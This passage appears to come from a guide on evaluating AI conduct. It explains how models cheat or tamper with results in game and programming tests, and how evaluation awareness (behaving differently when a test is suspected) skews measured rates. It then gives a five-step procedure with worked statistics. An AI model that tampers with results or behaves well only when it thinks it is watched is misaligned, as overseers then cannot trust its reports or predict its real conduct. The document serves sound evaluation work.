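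In most of those environments, at least one model rarely cheated. This is a useful check for anyone designing a similar test, because if every model cheats, the instructions may be unclear or the task may leave no reasonable alternative. The test is more likely to reveal a difference between models when some of them behave well under the same conditions.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, is a particular problem in games because it can distort results in either direction. A model may cheat, rob or threaten because it thinks the setting is fictional, as agents in simulated towns may have done. It may instead behave well because it suspects someone is checking its conduct.

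Suppose a model cheats in 30% of runs when it thinks it is only playing a game and in 2% when it suspects a safety test, and would cheat in 10% of comparable situations in real use. If it suspects a safety test in half of the runs and thinks the rest are games, the evaluator will measure 16%, which is too high. If it suspects a safety test in 90% of the runs, the evaluator will measure about 5%, which is too low. The evaluator cannot tell from the overall rate alone whether it is too high or too low.

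In some evaluations, recent models very often voice suspicion that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. In November 2026, Anthropic found that the model voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

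The 96% figure covers one set of tests, so it isn't the rate in chess matches or ordinary conversations. Considering a possibility is also different from being convinced of it or acting on it. But such a high rate makes it nearly impossible to do a common check, which is to compare the runs in which a model voices suspicion with those in which it doesn't. Only about four of every 100 runs would be in the second group.

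Counting voiced suspicions can also miss some awareness, because a model does not necessarily write down everything that influences its answer. Comparing runs with and without voiced suspicion could mislead even with enough runs in both groups, because an implausible detail might make the model suspicious and also make cheating seem harmless. Deliberately changing the scenario and checking whether the behaviour changes is a better test.

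### A procedure for testing conduct

An evaluator who has seen a model tamper with a chess game can test how far the behaviour extends in five steps:

1. Reword the scenario. Write at least five versions with the same facts, permissions and possible actions. Some should ask the model to "win" and others to "play the best game you can", and every version should say equally clearly whether tampering is allowed.
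2. Remove the game language. Replace the match with ordinary work that creates the same temptation, such as improving a program until it passes a speed test that it cannot pass honestly. The model should again be able to tamper with the result or report that it failed.
3. Vary the stakes. Change what the model can achieve by cheating and how much harm the cheating would do, one at a time. Record how often the model voices suspicion in each version, since a dramatic scenario may look more like a test.
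4. Compare the results with logs from real use, with suitable protection for users' privacy. The comparison should include only tasks in which the model faced a similar obstacle and had a similar chance to cheat.
5. Report what stays constant, along with the range of results across the versions and any version in which the behaviour disappeared.

Suppose the evaluator runs each of five wordings 40 times in each of four settings and finds these average rates of tampering:

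| | Little harm from cheating | Serious harm from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Chess match | 40% | 38% |
| Programming task | 12% | 3% |

Tampering occurs in all four settings, so it does not depend entirely on chess. But when cheating does little harm, the rate is more than three times as high in chess as in programming, so 40% would be a poor estimate for programming work. In the programming task, the rate falls when cheating would do serious harm. The model may be responding to the harm, or it may be more likely to treat the task as a test. If its output mentions a possible test in 20% of the low-harm runs and 90% of the high-harm runs, the evaluator cannot yet tell which explanation is right.

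The 200 runs in each setting are less informative than 200 separate scenarios, because they repeat five wordings 40 times each. If four wordings produce no tampering and the fifth produces it every time, the average is 20%, but the result depends on something in the fifth wording. The evaluator should therefore publish the rate for each wording and add new wordings before adding many more runs of the old ones.

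Real logs provide another check. If 3,000 comparable tasks contain no tampering, the true rate in such tasks is probably below 0.1%, because the upper 95% limit when no tampering is found is roughly three divided by the number of tasks. This assumes that reviewers would have noticed any tampering. The estimate also applies only to situations like those in the logs, where the model may rarely have met an obstacle it could not overcome honestly. If only 30 of the tasks included such an obstacle, the upper limit for those tasks is about 10%, which is compatible with the 3% rate in the high-harm programming test.
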